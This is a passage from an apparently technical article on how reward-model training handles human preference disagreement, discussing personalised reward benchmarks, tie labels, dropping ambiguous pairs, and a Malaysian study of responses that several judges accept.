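Existing tests suggest that real preferences overlap a good deal. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) builds its pairs from individual users' stated needs. Reward models without the user's profile still pick the right response 70 to 75 percent of the time, whereas unrelated tastes would give 50 percent. The paper attributes this to overlap between personal standards and general ones, such as clear structure. It attributes the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences, though some of it may be ordinary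 model error.

A model can also learn opposed preferences when the prompt states which one applies. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model scores the two responses about equally, which satisfies neither user. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models on dilemmas that each came with two opposing preferences and a separate answer to suit each preference.

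They tested the models on multiple-choice questions that included the preference to follow. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Questions with one preference | Questions with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.3 | 63.5 |
| Examples of the first preference only | 85.3 | 35.3 |
| Examples of the opposite preference only | 33.7 | 85.6 |
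| Both together, with the paper's method | 88.3 | 81.8 |

The examples conflict only if the model's input doesn't indicate which preference each one follows. Most of the gain seems to come from including both sides. With an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning on both averaged 86.6 percent, close to the 88.9 percent achieved by the paper's own method. But these preferences can be described briefly, for example as a liking for risk or a dislike of it, and many people share each one. When rankings are uniformly random, no description shorter than the ranking itself describes a person's taste.

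### What to do with the prompt

A developer who suspects that people share no preference on a prompt has several options. The table's second column gives the average rank of the poem a reader ends up with if rankings are exactly uniform.

| Option | Average rank | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the prompt | 4.5 | Comparisons that are too vague to judge | Cues from other prompts still affect the scores |
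| Mark a tie | 4.5 | Strong evidence of an even split | Hides opposed camps and weak preferences |
| Use soft labels | 4.5 | Large panels | Small panels give noisy targets |
| Personalise | 1 for people who ranked the poems, 4.5 for others | Returning users with firm tastes | Little carries over to new users or new poems |
| Offer three different responses | 2.25 | Short responses that people can compare | Takes reading time and requires variety |

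Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for handling disagreement in which labellers can abstain and are asked the same questions more than once. If many labellers abstain, the developer should ask for more information. If few abstain but disagreement persists when the same people answer again, the developer should personalise. If neither is common, the developer should clean up the disagreement as noise. Labellers with firm but unrelated rankings would lead to personalisation. Labellers who choose at random and never abstain would lead to cleaning, but an evenly split pair has no underlying preference to recover, so a tie label makes more sense.

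The rule needs a lot of data to classify each pair confidently. In the paper's simulations, the two kinds of disagreement lie at least 0.13 from the cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing 95 percent confidence for a single pair would then require about 9,000 repeated judgements, but the simulations used at most 64 per pair. It is more practical to repeat questions across a whole category, such as short poems, and treat its prompts alike.

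Dropping pairs is common because it is simple. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, Liu and colleagues discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't tell which response was better. They describe vague questions where both responses asked for clarification and differed only in phrasing. Dropping those pairs loses little. For the rain poems, the developer would also have to leave the prompt out of the policy's training, because otherwise the reward model would still score the poems using whatever it had learned from other data.

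Discarding ties may also leave a model poor at recognising them. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests whether a model gives similar scores to several correct answers while ranking them above wrong ones. The main 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 84.1 percent on the whole test, more than any model from another group in the comparison. On Ties it scored 81.2 percent, while several larger models scored between 86 and 91. The larger models' size may explain the difference, and equally correct answers are not the same as poems people disagree about.

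A tie label avoids that weakness but does not show why the votes were even. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and vote against information about grants for low-income students, who depend on that information. If the two groups were equal in size and their votes tied, the label would not show how much more the low-income students had at stake.

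Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) go further in *Hidden Consensus*, arguing that reducing people's judgements to a single target hides responses that are valid from different points of view. For example, if someone asks when Malaysia became independent, one answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Both answers may deserve a place, but a vote would discard one.

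In a test of this, 20 people in Malaysia judged responses to 107 prompts about local life. Three people separately judged each prompt's three responses, and could accept any number of them, including none. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three judges. Choosing one winner on those prompts would have discarded a response that most of the judges accepted.

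That figure is weaker evidence of distinct points of view than it appears. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If they had accepted each response independently at random with that probability, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended a discarded response on coherent cultural or practical grounds.

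But the objection to choosing a single winner doesn't depend on those reasons. A person can rank D above A and still be happy with either, and rankings don't record this. The objection applies most strongly to majority labels, which make one response the winner and the rest losers. A target of one half lets the model keep producing all the responses, but only to the extent that the reference model already does. Personalisation gives people responses that suit them, but they may never see the others.

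Offering several responses deals with the objection more directly and requires no knowledge of the reader. Unlike a policy that varies its answers in proportion to public support, it lets the reader choose. It suits poems, titles and designs better than long reports, which take time to compare. It doesn't work if training has made the responses nearly identical, or if a system has to act on one answer without asking.

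The Malaysian data gives a rough idea of the benefit. The most accepted response to each prompt satisfied its judges 89 percent of the time. But the same three people picked that response and judged it, so the figure would have been about 86 percent even if each person had independently had a 65 percent chance of accepting each response. New readers might well accept these responses less often. With all three responses available, participants found at least one acceptable in 98 percent of cases.
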